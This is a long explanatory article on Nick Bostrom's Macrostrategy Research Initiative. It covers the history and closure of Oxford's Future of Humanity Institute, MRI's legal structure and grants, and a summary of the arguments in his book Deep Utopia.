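# The Macrostrategy Research Initiative: Nick Bostrom's work after the Future of Humanity Institute

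## What macrostrategy is, and how its Oxford institute came to close

The Macrostrategy Research Initiative (MRI) is a small nonprofit through which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked since April 2024. That month, the University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he had founded there in 2005. Bostrom, who is Swedish, studied philosophy, mathematics, physics and computational neuroscience. He is best known for arguing that we may be living in a computer simulation, and for *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestselling book on the dangers of AI that greatly outperforms the best human minds.

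Macrostrategy is the study of how the things people do today may shape humanity's long-term future. Bostrom pioneered the field, according to the *Macrostrategy* entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good). Anders Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2006 until it closed, recalls in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that the word came into use there only in the later years. He writes that the institute assumed from the start that people can investigate humanity's long-term outcomes with some rigour, and that the results can bear on decisions made now. Neither assumption is obvious, and FHI's researchers spent much of their time testing how far each one held.

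Macrostrategy borders on several other fields, including forecasting. Forecasters estimate the date or probability of an event, and FHI did some of this work. Its researchers surveyed AI specialists on when machines would match human performance and found little consensus. Macrostrategists use such estimates as only one input when working out what should be done. Even if the specialists had all agreed on 2045, macrostrategists would still have to consider whether a government should try to bring the date forward, push it back or leave it alone.

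Policy analysts usually start from a goal that someone else has set, such as reducing hospital deaths, and compare ways of reaching it over years or decades. Macrostrategists don't start with a fixed goal, and they may look millions of years ahead. FHI staff also wrote policy papers, including a 2021 report on British resilience to extreme risks, but they first needed a reason to think extreme risks deserved more attention than ordinary ones.

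Macrostrategy is hardest to distinguish from the ranking of charitable causes. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI and a founder of effective altruism, showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a careless funder can lose 99% of the good they could have done. Ord was comparing programmes on a scale that most people accept, whereas macrostrategy is more abstract and includes hypotheses that would change the scale. One is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", that there may be some level of technology that devastates almost any civilisation reaching it without first achieving the right kind of global coordination. Comparing charities would never have uncovered this hypothesis, which, if true, matters for nearly every cause.

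### Crucial considerations and existential risk

Much of FHI's macrostrategic work consisted of looking for what Bostrom calls crucial considerations, which are ideas or facts that, if taken into account, would overturn a conclusion about what to do rather than merely adjust it. Sandberg compares finding one to discovering that you have been holding the map upside down. A walker who discovers this has to turn round, because walking has taken them further from their destination.

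Existential risk shaped the institute more than any other consideration. An existential risk is one that would destroy humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition covers extinction, the clearest case, but also futures in which people survive and can never achieve what they otherwise might have. For this reason, Ord and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, also of FHI, later tied the definition to the loss of expected future value.

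In his 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", written before FHI existed, Bostrom shows how a single consideration can reverse a plan. The plan is for humanity to develop technology and spread through space as fast as it can. Stars are burning, and nobody is using the energy, which an advanced civilisation could turn into worthwhile lives. Tom Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a journalist's book on people who work to prevent global disasters, quotes the paper's estimate that at least 10^46 potential lives are lost for each century that humanity delays settling its own galactic supercluster. Anyone who judges outcomes by adding up everybody's well-being, as utilitarians do, therefore seems forced to accept the plan.

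Then comes the thought that humanity might destroy itself before it gets there. Let V be the value of the whole future if settlement starts at once, T the time for which the resources last, t the length of a delay, and p the probability of an existential catastrophe before settlement. If the resources drain away evenly, which is a simplification, the expected value of a plan is

(1 − p) × (1 − t/T) × V

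In an example with invented numbers, resources last a billion years and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. With no delay, the plan is worth 0.80V, where V is its value if catastrophe is avoided. Waiting a century reduces that by one ten-millionth. If people use the century to lower the risk to 19%, the plan is worth just under 0.81V, and the gain is more than 100,000 times the loss. On these numbers, a planner could wait about 12 million years before the loss from delay outweighed the gain from a one-percentage-point reduction in risk.

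Both conclusions rest on the same values and on the same fact that the stars are burning. The size of the future is a much better reason to be careful than to hurry, because a catastrophe would forfeit all of V, while a delay would forfeit only a small fraction of it.

The reversal depends on two assumptions, and a critic can dispute either. The first is that people who do not yet exist count in the sum. For someone who cares only about people now alive, the relevant T is a few decades, and a century's delay would lose everything. The second is that waiting makes us safer. If each year brings a risk of nuclear war or an engineered plague, then delay raises p, and the case for haste returns. A further consideration could reverse the answer again, and no one can show that every relevant consideration has been found. Bostrom told Ough that humanity's ignorance here is profound, and that what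 we have yet to learn might radically change the overall picture.

At FHI, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and the biologist Michael Bonsall used the fossil record to put an upper limit on the yearly chance that natural hazards wipe out humanity. People can only look back on a past that their species survived, so a record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and FHI researchers spent years working out how to correct for this. Sandberg reports that even after this correction, the limit gave a strong case that most existential risk now comes from human activity, which matters for policy because people can choose to do less of it.

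Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of the institute's research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. Cremer thinks it is a mistake to treat threats such as AI, pandemics and climate change separately, and would instead study the institutions and incentives that raise the level of risk across the whole system. Ough gives the example of factory farming, which makes animal-borne pandemics more frequent while people worried about extinction work on better protective equipment. The usual reply at FHI was that studying these underlying causes is legitimate but unlikely to give a small institute quick results, which defends how FHI divided its work but doesn't show that its categories were the right ones.

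### The institute, 2005 to 2014

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when he learned through the philosopher Julian Savulescu that James Martin was planning to fund research on the future at the university. Martin was an information technology entrepreneur who had become a futurist. According to institute lore, he and Bostrom were seated together at a donors' dinner. Bostrom remembers no single turning point, only that he made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history. A small part of it funded a few people for three years, in what Bostrom named the Future of Humanity Institute.

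Bostrom hired three researchers. He wanted people who could work in areas that had no settled method, and he offered them contracts of two or three years in an ugly office building. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual journals. Meetings were nearly all about ideas. Sandberg defends the short contracts as the only way to take a chance on unusual candidates, perhaps 30% of whom got an extension, because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss people.

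For the first few years money was tight, and the available funding shaped the research. The institute mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement, under a European Union grant, while its work on global catastrophes and on how to reason under great uncertainty grew. By 2010 it was winding down the enhancement work, because its likely impact over the coming years looked minor compared with that of catastrophic risks and AI. Sandberg describes this as normal for the institute, whose researchers would find a neglected topic, show that progress on it was possible, draw people in and then hand it over.

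AI became FHI's main focus through a book on existential risks in general that Bostrom began writing in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, where attendees read an early manuscript, and hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey in 2011 and 2012 to work on technical safety. This work drew on two claims that FHI researchers had been formalising: that high intelligence does not guarantee good motives, and that an AI with almost any goal will find it useful to acquire power and resources. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser illustrates both claims with a system that someone sets to improve a factory's output and that ends up turning the Earth into paperclip plants.

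The book brought the institute fame and, soon afterwards, much more money. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Ough raises the possibility that company heads such as Altman might have been less alert to the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. If so, Bostrom helped to speed up the development he was warning about, which would be a crucial consideration itself. Alluding to the old remark about the French Revolution, Bostrom says it is too early to tell what effect the institute has had on the world.

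### From the freeze to the closure

Ough's chapter is the fullest history of FHI's closure, but it needs to be read with some care. Bostrom hosts it on his website. Ough interviewed Bostrom and many former FHI staff, but the chair of the philosophy faculty declined to comment, and the university answered a detailed list of questions with a statement it had already released. An earlier version, published by the magazine *Asterisk* and cited here as Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, carries a notice that the magazine receives money from Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's largest donor. The chapter agrees well with Sandberg's report and with press coverage on dates and events, but its account of the faculty's motives comes mostly from one side.

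Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff and was larger than the faculty that housed it. Former employees told Ough that relations had worsened from 2018, when a new faculty chair arrived. A freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university and dates it to late that year, while Sandberg and FHI's closure statement attribute both freezes to the faculty and give only the year. Negotiations occasionally eased the hiring freeze, but staff contracts were so short that FHI would shrink whenever it could not hire. Its AI governance team, by then its largest, left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation.

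In August 2021 Cotton-Barratt, who had built the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned. His letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some allies, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticised his management. Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to spend time communicating with staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it to them. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but set FHI back administratively by about a year. Cotton-Barratt said in 2024 that he had hoped it would help the institute improve.

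Tanya Singh, who had run much of FHI's operations, left in June 2022. By then, the headcount was back to its 2017 level. The faculty lent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of Singh's hours. The website went unchanged because FHI's staff could no longer update it.

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent in 1996, aged 23, to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for future technology. He had heard that someone was searching the list's archive. In a discussion of offensive ways of communicating, he had written that he liked the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and thought it true. He had added that he did not dislike black people but thought their average IQ was probably lower, and had used a racial slur to describe how most listeners would take the sentence. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom repudiated the message, called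 it disgusting and wrote that he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He attributed disparities in cognitive capacity partly to unequal schooling, nutrition and health care. He wrote that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise and that he would leave the question to others.

That last passage drew nearly as much anger as the email. Émile Torres, the philosopher and former longtermist who had found the email, took it and the apology together as evidence that longtermism grew out of eugenics, and other critics agreed. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. In the apology, Bostrom denied supporting eugenics as commonly understood, but favoured wide parental choice over genetic screening and some forms of enhancement. Some of FHI's staff disapproved of the apology, and one alumnus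 called it insensitive. In *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported students' disgust and unease. The university told the paper that it condemned the views in the strongest terms, and the faculty's board rejected both the views and the language.

The university suspended Bostrom during its inquiry and forbade him to contact colleagues or do any FHI work. Staff told Ough that when they asked what would happen to the institute, they got no answer because the university regarded that as a matter for the director. The inquiry ended on 10 August 2023, and Bostrom went back to work. The university said it did not consider him a racist or think he held racist views, and that it considered his apology sincere. Bostrom reproduces this finding, with one cut, beneath the apology. MRI, the nonprofit he would move to, was registered as a company that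 same month.

His senior colleagues had meanwhile discussed handing the management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university or transferring to the Faculty of Physics. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford connection, and they suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the transfer. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Ough's chapter omits that announcement, which makes the closure seem more sudden than it can have been. It describes how, in March 2024, a university IT worker told the AI researcher Lewis Hammond that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

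### Why it closed

FHI's former staff blame the faculty's administration. Their closure statement cited "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg calls the last years a gradual suffocation. During the first wave of COVID-19, for example, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project and found a donor willing to pay for medium-range forecasts covering the whole world. Some of the money would have gone to outside software engineers, the university could not easily accept it on those terms, and the expansion never happened. It was also nearly impossible to make senior hires from disciplines other than philosophy, a serious handicap for an interdisciplinary institute. Every former employee whom Ough interviewed believed that the freezes and related measures were meant to throttle FHI's work. Their agreement is good evidence of how staff experienced these measures, but poor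 evidence of what the faculty intended.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run FHI from 2011, remembers it differently. He wrote after the closure that in those years the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", often over procedures that had little to do with its intellectual freedom. When he arrived, colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. He began meeting the man once a month to explain what FHI wanted to do, and nearly all of it proved possible, sometimes through a process that FHI had been skipping, which had made extra work for the administrator. Ó hÉigeartaigh credits Bostrom with many right decisions in defence of the institute's independence, and acknowledges that by the later years the friction may have become too entrenched for monthly meetings to help.

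This testimony carries weight because it comes from an insider with no wish to see FHI fail, and because Sandberg's otherwise loyal report concedes much of it. Sandberg lists among FHI's failures too little investment in university politics, serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and an informal structure that the institute outgrew. Smaller irritations included a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and failed to cancel, which left the faculty paying the monthly charges.

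The university has said very little about the closure. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers how best to structure its academic research, that it had decided to close the institute after doing so, and that it recognised the institute's contribution to an emerging field. In the version of the statement in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the university called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. Neither version gives a reason. Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom, who says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and, when he asked, that the email had played no part.

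The order of events gives that denial some support. The freezes came more than two years before the email surfaced, and Cotton-Barratt was describing damaged relations with the university in 2021, so the email can't have started the decline. It could still have lost FHI whatever goodwill might have saved it in 2023. Nothing on the public record rules that out, since the decision not to renew contracts came within months of the inquiry's end.

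Hostility to FHI's subject matter explains less of the closure than its admirers sometimes suggest. When FHI closed, the same faculty still housed the Global Priorities Institute, a younger centre that also researched large questions about the future but whose work looked more like conventional academic philosophy. Within four months, Oxford had announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the faculty, promising big-picture thinking about AI with an entirely new staff. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. A faculty that judged work by papers had little reason to tolerate an institute that was larger than the faculty itself, wrote fewer papers as its funding grew, and was hard to manage. Only the faculty's members could explain why it chose 2020 for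 the freeze, and none of them has done so in public.

Bostrom was in an Alpine chalet working on a book when he heard the news. He told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020, as the rules multiplied, and that the closure was a relief. Asked what he would do next, he said he was a free man, in no hurry to put the chains back on, and had had enough of academia.

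## The organisation: legal form, people, money and remit

MRI is a British company, registered as Macrostrategy Research Initiative Limited (company number 15054502). Its only director is Toby Newberry, not Bostrom. The Companies House entry, *MACROSTRATEGY RESEARCH INITIATIVE LIMITED*, gives Newberry's occupation as chief of staff and the appointment date as 7 August 2023. It lists no other officers, current or resigned, so Newberry is the only one the company has had.

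Under British law, a company's directors run it and are responsible for its accounts. Newberry is therefore legally responsible for MRI, but may not decide what it works on. A founder can control a company without joining its board by holding the votes that appoint and remove directors, and a list of officers doesn't show who holds those votes.

Bostrom calls MRI a nonprofit, which describes what an organisation does with any surplus and isn't a type of company. "Limited" means only that the people behind the company aren't personally liable for its debts. Many British nonprofits are companies limited by guarantee, which have no shareholders to pay. Their members each promise a small sum, often £1, in case the company fails. Some of these companies also register as charities, which gives them tax relief and places them under a regulator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of MRI's funders,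 lists the company in a column headed "Receiving Charity", but the column also includes Ovelle Bio Corp. and Pronomos Capital Management, LLC, so the heading is no evidence that MRI is a registered charity.

Newberry was appointed eight months before Oxford closed FHI and three days before the university ended its inquiry into Bostrom's old email. FHI's senior staff had been discussing whether to leave the university, which would have required some kind of legal body, and at the time anyone could register a British company online for £12. The date suggests that somebody wanted a fallback, but it doesn't show that Bostrom had decided to leave or had any part in the registration. In Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, his post at MRI begins in 2024, so the company probably existed for some months before he worked there.

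### The people

Bostrom usually gives his title as founder and principal researcher, as he does in his CV and on his website. *Media resources and contact information*, an undated page for journalists on another website devoted to his work, lists him as founder and director of research. None of these pages names another researcher at MRI, although the second title suggests that there are others.

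Newberry had already worked for several years at FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, according to a 2024 comment on the EA Forum (*Nick Bostrom's website now lists him as "Principal Researcher, Macrostrategy Research Initiative"*). MRI's only director therefore came from the same small group of Oxford institutes as its founder. A chief of staff usually organises one senior person's work rather than managing a research department. Bostrom also has an executive assistant, Emily Campbell, who handles press and most other enquiries. He doesn't say whether she is employed by MRI, by him or by somebody else.

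The commenter could not find a website for MRI in 2024, and it still appears not to have one. (The Macrostrategy Partnership, which does have a website, is a different organisation.) Bostrom's papers, newsletter and contact details are on his personal site. He gives no office address for MRI. As of July 2025, his CV listed his address as St Cross College, Oxford, but it also said his fellowship there had ended in 2014, so the address may be out of date.

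### A remit built around one person

The clearest public description of MRI's purpose comes from a funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within effective altruism, which described it as a nonprofit that "facilitates and amplifies Nick Bostrom's work". Facilitating would ordinarily cover research help, editing, travel and administration, and amplifying would cover publicity, translations and talks. MRI could do all of this without a research programme separate from Bostrom's own.

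MRI exists to facilitate Bostrom's work, so it would have no purpose if he stopped working. Founders of an institute usually raise money and hire people for an agenda that can survive the departure of any of them. FHI fitted this pattern loosely, since Bostrom often picked people before topics, but those people had their own research programmes. If Bostrom had left in 2015, Ord could have kept measuring existential risks and Sandberg could have kept studying the physical limits of advanced civilisations.

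Bostrom told Ough that he thought of FHI's researchers as jewels and of the institute as a setting that would let each of them shine with as few distractions as possible. MRI seems to be designed to do this for one researcher, Bostrom himself. That fits what former colleagues have said about him. Tanya Singh, who was at times his assistant at FHI, told Ough that she had knocked on his office door only seven or eight times in five years, because an interruption could ruin his day. His solitude made work harder at FHI, where dozens of people needed decisions from him. At MRI he is a principal researcher with a chief of staff and no department, so his working alone causes much less difficulty for others.

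Bostrom also sees less need for another institute, because he thinks FHI "essentially served its purpose" now that the kind of work it was set up to do has much broader support. That is a fair argument against rebuilding FHI in full, but it doesn't settle whether Bostrom works better alone. Sandberg thinks that concentrations of creative people have mattered a great deal in history, and gave Ough the examples of Vienna's cafés in the 1920s and the Xerox laboratory in California where much of personal computing began. A researcher can get comments on a draft by email from anywhere, but it is harder to replace the chance conversations in which a colleague notices a mistake.

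MRI studies whatever Bostrom is working on. He writes that the general aim of his research is to understand humanity's "macrostrategic situation". He compares people to ants that busily carry needles from place to place with little idea of why they do it or whether it will turn out to have been good. That aim covers his whole career, and he doesn't present it as MRI's mission statement.

Bostrom's topics and formats have changed. He now thinks mostly about superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Ough reports that *Deep Utopia* (2024) may well be Bostrom's last book, because books take years and he considers shorter projects better suited to a time when AGI is near. A small nonprofit can support a series of papers more easily than the large surveys and forecasting projects that FHI ran.

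### The money

Three grants to MRI are public, totalling $380,000. Two, of $170,000 and $60,000, came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects applications, asks independent assessors to judge them, and passes the assessors' recommendations to wealthy donors. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and occasionally visited FHI, funded both. The Long-Term Future Fund made the third grant, of $150,000, in January 2025.

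The $170,000 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, which had twelve assessors (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). Every applicant first had to ask for a "speculation grant", an early award made before the assessors' final recommendations (*SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, 2024). MRI received the whole $170,000 as a speculation grant. The assessors later recommended $154,000, so MRI kept what it had and got nothing further.

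The fund sent this money to Lightcone Infrastructure, the Californian nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong. Lightcone, a registered charity, was the legal recipient and accepted the grant on MRI's behalf. The fund probably used this arrangement because its charitable account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation can pay American charities much more easily than small foreign companies. Lightcone has done the same for several individual researchers, so its name on the grant doesn't mean it took part in MRI's work. The fund lists MRI's own company as the recipient of the $60,000 awarded in the 2025 round.

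Both of Tallinn's grants were for general support, so MRI can spend the money as it sees fit. The public list of supporters is short, and his grants make up about 60% of the known total. His share may be larger if his indirect funding is counted. Through the same process, the Long-Term Future Fund was awarded $1,417,000 of his money in the second half of 2021 and $692,000 in the second half of 2023, but nobody can trace that money through to MRI.

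These are small sums for this field. In the 2025 round, assessors recommended $258,000 for the research of John Wentworth and $202,000 for that of James Payor, two individuals who work on AI safety. MRI, with one of the best-known names in the field, got less than a quarter of Wentworth's amount. The comparison is a poor measure of what the assessors thought of Bostrom, because they were deciding how much good an additional dollar would do. An applicant that has other income or asks for little may get a small grant however highly the assessors rate its work.

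At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, $380,000 is roughly £290,000. If an experienced employee costs £80,000 a year, including employer's taxes, pension and equipment, the grants would cover about three and a half years of one person's work. Over the 32 months from FHI's closure to December 2026, that would pay for between one and two people at a time, perhaps a chief of staff and a part-time assistant, or Bostrom and very little else. Open Philanthropy once put FHI's spending at around £1 million a year. At that rate, the same money would have lasted less than four months.

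No 2026 grant to MRI is publicly known. As of mid-November, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had not listed MRI among the recipients of its 2026 round. A shortage of money doesn't explain MRI's absence, because the fund expected to distribute $63.64 million, more than double the top of its earlier estimate, and it supported projects as small as a mathematics conference on category theory, which got $30,000. MRI may not have applied, and the fund warns that its list can lag behind its decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund can't make another grant, because its parent organisation has shut it and opened a Transformative AI Fund in its place, as EA Funds announced in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

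The total of $380,000 is a minimum, because private donors don't have to announce their gifts and Bostrom may pay for some of his work out of income from books and lectures. His pages and the funders' lists don't give MRI's budget, number of employees or salaries, or show whether it has advisers or a plan for continuing without its founder. British companies have to file accounts every year, but the law has let small ones publish little more than a balance sheet. Such accounts show what a company owns and owes, but usually not who gave it money.

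### Which works belong to MRI

Bostrom lists only his MRI post after leaving Oxford, so research he began after April 2024 is MRI's in the sense that he worked at no other institution. His paper on open global investment, a proposal to let people and states around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI, dates from 2025, and his paper on when to build superintelligence dates from 2026. Neither is on the July 2025 version of his CV. MRI can claim these two works with most confidence, although his pages don't show how much of the work, if any, its staff did.

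"AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", which asks whether new AI systems should respect norms set by much more powerful beings elsewhere, is harder to assign to either FHI or MRI. Bostrom lists it as a 2024 working paper without giving a month, so it could be one of FHI's last papers, if he wrote most of it before 16 April, or one of MRI's first. Since working papers are open to revision, he may also have drafted it at FHI and revised it at MRI.

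Publication dates can also mislead in the other direction. Bostrom lists "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society", written with the researcher Carl Shulman, as forthcoming in a Cambridge journal in 2025, but the current version on his website is from 2023, when he was still at Oxford. Counting MRI's output by year of publication would include this paper, which he and Shulman had largely finished before he took up his post there.

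*Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would live for if technology had solved their practical problems, came out on 27 March 2024, twenty days before FHI closed. MRI had been a company for more than seven months by then, but Bostrom wrote the book over several years as a professor at Oxford. If MRI contributed, it more likely helped the book reach readers. Bostrom spent part of 2024 on a publicity campaign, and an audiobook, a Chinese translation and a second English printing have since appeared. The word "amplifies" would fit this work, though Bostrom doesn't say who organised it.

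## Deep Utopia: what gives life value when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would live for if AI went well. He supposes that humanity develops superintelligence safely and uses the resulting wealth and technology well, until no practical problem still needs anyone's effort. He calls this a solved world, and he assumes it for the sake of argument without predicting it. The Kirkus review of the book quotes his definition of the problem as "the problem we will face after we have solved all the other problems".

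Older utopias were mostly about having enough. Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese. In *AI and the meaning of life*, an interview with Bostrom for The Independent, Cuthbertson points out that by a peasant's standards anyone with a full refrigerator and a delivery app already lives there. Such people still have plenty to do and complain about.

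In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom explained that small improvements are easy to want. The present world would plainly be better without childhood leukaemia. But as improvements accumulate, the result eventually stops being attractive, because people's goals depend on their present circumstances, and a life without any of their current projects seems like somebody else's. He compares the things people have to do, such as paying the rent and brushing their teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Nobody has ever lived without these demands, so nobody knows what such a life would be like.

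### Abundance, unemployment and redundancy

A civilisation reaches technological maturity when it has nearly every capability that is physically possible and worth developing. Bostrom calls one such capability "autopotency". *New Book Summary*, a digest from the website ToSummarise, describes it as the ability to modify oneself and one's own mental states. A solved world combines technological maturity with governance good enough to put the technology to use.

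People in a solved world wouldn't get everything they wanted. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to add another 20 metres, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. People would still want more, but they couldn't get it by working, because AI would do any job better and more cheaply than they could.

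Bostrom sorts utopias by how much they do away with. *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Smith's review on a Times of Israel blog, describes them in order. In the mildest, people have better laws and customs, which might be feminist, Marxist or something else. In a post-scarcity utopia, resources are abundant, but people still have to work to make use of them. In a post-work utopia, nobody needs a job. In a post-instrumental utopia, nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose. In a plastic utopia, people can also reshape their bodies and minds as they like.

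The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left*, a column on the book, describes a "post-scarcity" utopia in which AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost, but this is a world without jobs, which is different from a world of abundance. A village with an enormous harvest to bring in by hand has both abundance and jobs, and jobs can vanish without general abundance if machines do all the work and their owners keep the proceeds. Smith uses Bill Gates to show how a world without jobs differs from a post-instrumental one, in which effort has no use at all. Gates doesn't have to work, but he still has to brush his teeth and exercise. In a post-instrumental world, his teeth would stay clean without any effort from him, and a pill would keep him fit.

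Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and considers it a relatively superficial problem, according to a review of the book by the philosopher Hammerton (2024). His solution is a leisure culture. Schools would teach children to enjoy and appreciate things rather than to be useful, and adults would fill their days with art, sport, nature, food, conversation and spiritual life. He supports this with historical cases, and The Economist lists aristocrats, bohemians, monks, athletes and the retired as groups who already live somewhat like this. All of these groups have lived alongside people who worked, so they are better evidence that individuals can thrive without a job than that a whole society can.

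As societies have grown richer, people have mostly chosen to consume more rather than work less. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that his generation's descendants would work 15 hours a week. Average weekly hours in rich countries have fallen from more than 60 in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40. Bostrom concludes that "greed has triumphed over sloth". If no employer wanted human labour, people could no longer choose to work for extra income instead of taking more leisure.

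### Why hobbies go the way of jobs

Most of the book is about "deep redundancy", in which leisure loses its point too. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. People do many leisure activities partly for the sake of a result, such as a fit body or a well-chosen coat.
2. At technological maturity, anyone can get that result, or a better one, without doing the activity.
3. Effort that adds nothing to the result has no practical point.
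4. Much of what people value in these activities depends on their having a practical point.
5. So at technological maturity, much of what people value in leisure disappears, as the value of being useful at work already has.

Few people would dispute that some hobbies have useful results. The more doubtful claims are that a shortcut to those results always exists and that an activity loses its value when it stops being useful. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, reviewer Ginevra Davis reports that Bostrom tests the argument on one pastime after another and finds that many pastimes people call valuable in themselves have a large practical component.

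Exercise illustrates the argument well. Bostrom imagines nanobots that condition people's bodies while they sleep, so nobody would need to run to stay healthy. People who could modify their own mental states wouldn't need to run for the feeling afterwards either. Only those who like running itself would have a reason to continue, and people who hate exercise would be better off because they could stop.

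The practical purpose of shopping is to get things that suit the buyer. An AI that understood a person's taste well enough would choose a better coat than they could, so shopping for one themselves would take longer and get them a worse coat. This is less troubling than it sounds, because many people already browse without meaning to buy anything.

Learning is harder to replace, and Bostrom devotes a five-page handout to whether AI could edit knowledge and skills directly into a brain. Suppose it could, and someone woke up speaking French as well as a diligent student. They would lose nothing if they only wanted to read Proust. But if they wanted to master French by their own efforts, editing couldn't give them that, although it could add false memories of having done it.

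Raising children is the most disturbing case. Bostrom writes that a superintelligent AI could build "a perfect parent substitute", and that parents might then be "slightly harming" a child with any "DIY parenting" they indulged in. Davis adds that the substitute would even have the right flaws. Parents who insisted on doing the job themselves would disadvantage their child, whereas runners who ignored the nanobots would waste only their own time.

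The case assumes that what is good for a child doesn't depend on who provides it. A child may want their own mother at bedtime, and someone better at bedtimes can't give them that. Bostrom accepts that some results depend on who produces them, and Cuthbertson gives the example of a child's drawing for their parents, which a better drawing by a machine couldn't replace. The claim that a shortcut always exists is false wherever people care who did a thing. A defender of the argument could answer that a child raised by the AI from birth would want the AI at bedtime, so the parents would be needed only if they had made themselves needed from the start.

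### Five rings of defence

Bostrom replies with what he calls five rings of defence against futility. He starts with an empty life and adds one kind of value at a time.

The innermost ring is pleasure. With mature technology, people could feel intense pleasure for as long as they liked, without the squalor or after-effects of today's drugs. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that pleasure is intellectually uninteresting but might be the most important thing in utopia, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they could try it. He thinks removing suffering might be reason enough to want such a world, but he sets it aside in the book to concentrate on the good things that world could contain.

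Pleasure also removes the feeling of boredom. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, observes that the same technology could produce a sense of meaning, which people already report from mystical visions and the drug MDMA. Nobody in a solved world would need to feel that life was empty, but they might be wrong to feel that it was significant. More pleasure can't settle that, because a person could feel the same whether or not there was anything to be pleased about. Bostrom calls people who have pleasure and nothing else "pleasure blobs".

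He therefore adds the texture of experience, meaning the content that comes with the pleasure. People could enjoy contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness, as the blessed do in some traditional ideas of heaven. Alexander suggests that utopians could give themselves Harold Bloom's refined critical taste and spend eternity with the great books, as some scholars would already like to do. Their delight would then be a fitting response to something that really is good, though they would still only be spectators.

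Autotelic activities, which people do for their own sake, give them some things to do even when nothing needs doing. Smith mentions building sandcastles, watching birds and witty banter. Deep redundancy doesn't threaten such activities, because they have no separate result for a machine to deliver. But few activities are purely autotelic. A birdwatcher who wants to know whether the kingfishers have come back could ask an AI, and games hardly make sense to people who don't care about winning.

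Artificial purpose gives people a goal when nothing needs doing. Nobody needs a golf ball to go into 18 holes in sequence, but a player who adopts that aim has something to try for and can fail at it. Bostrom stresses that the aim has to include limits on the means. Golfers want to get the ball into the hole using only a club, so carrying it there by hand wouldn't achieve their goal. Utopians could bar AI from a task in the same way, and then no technological shortcut would count as success. This restores effort, skill and the chance of failure, but it gives nobody a reason to pick one goal over another. If the ball never goes in, the outcome is worse only by a standard that the player chose and could drop at any moment.

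Bostrom's outermost ring, "sociocultural entanglement", is for people who want a purpose they haven't made up. He explained it on the podcast with two people, A and B. A cares about B and wants B's preferences satisfied. B wants A to do a certain thing without help. This gives A a real purpose, because no other person or machine can satisfy that preference. B could even adopt the preference deliberately, as a gift to A. Bostrom admits this bare version is "a bit hokey" but thinks subtler versions are common. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, gave the example of a bride who asks a friend to speak at her wedding. She might be disappointed to learn that an AI had written every word, even if the speech was excellent.

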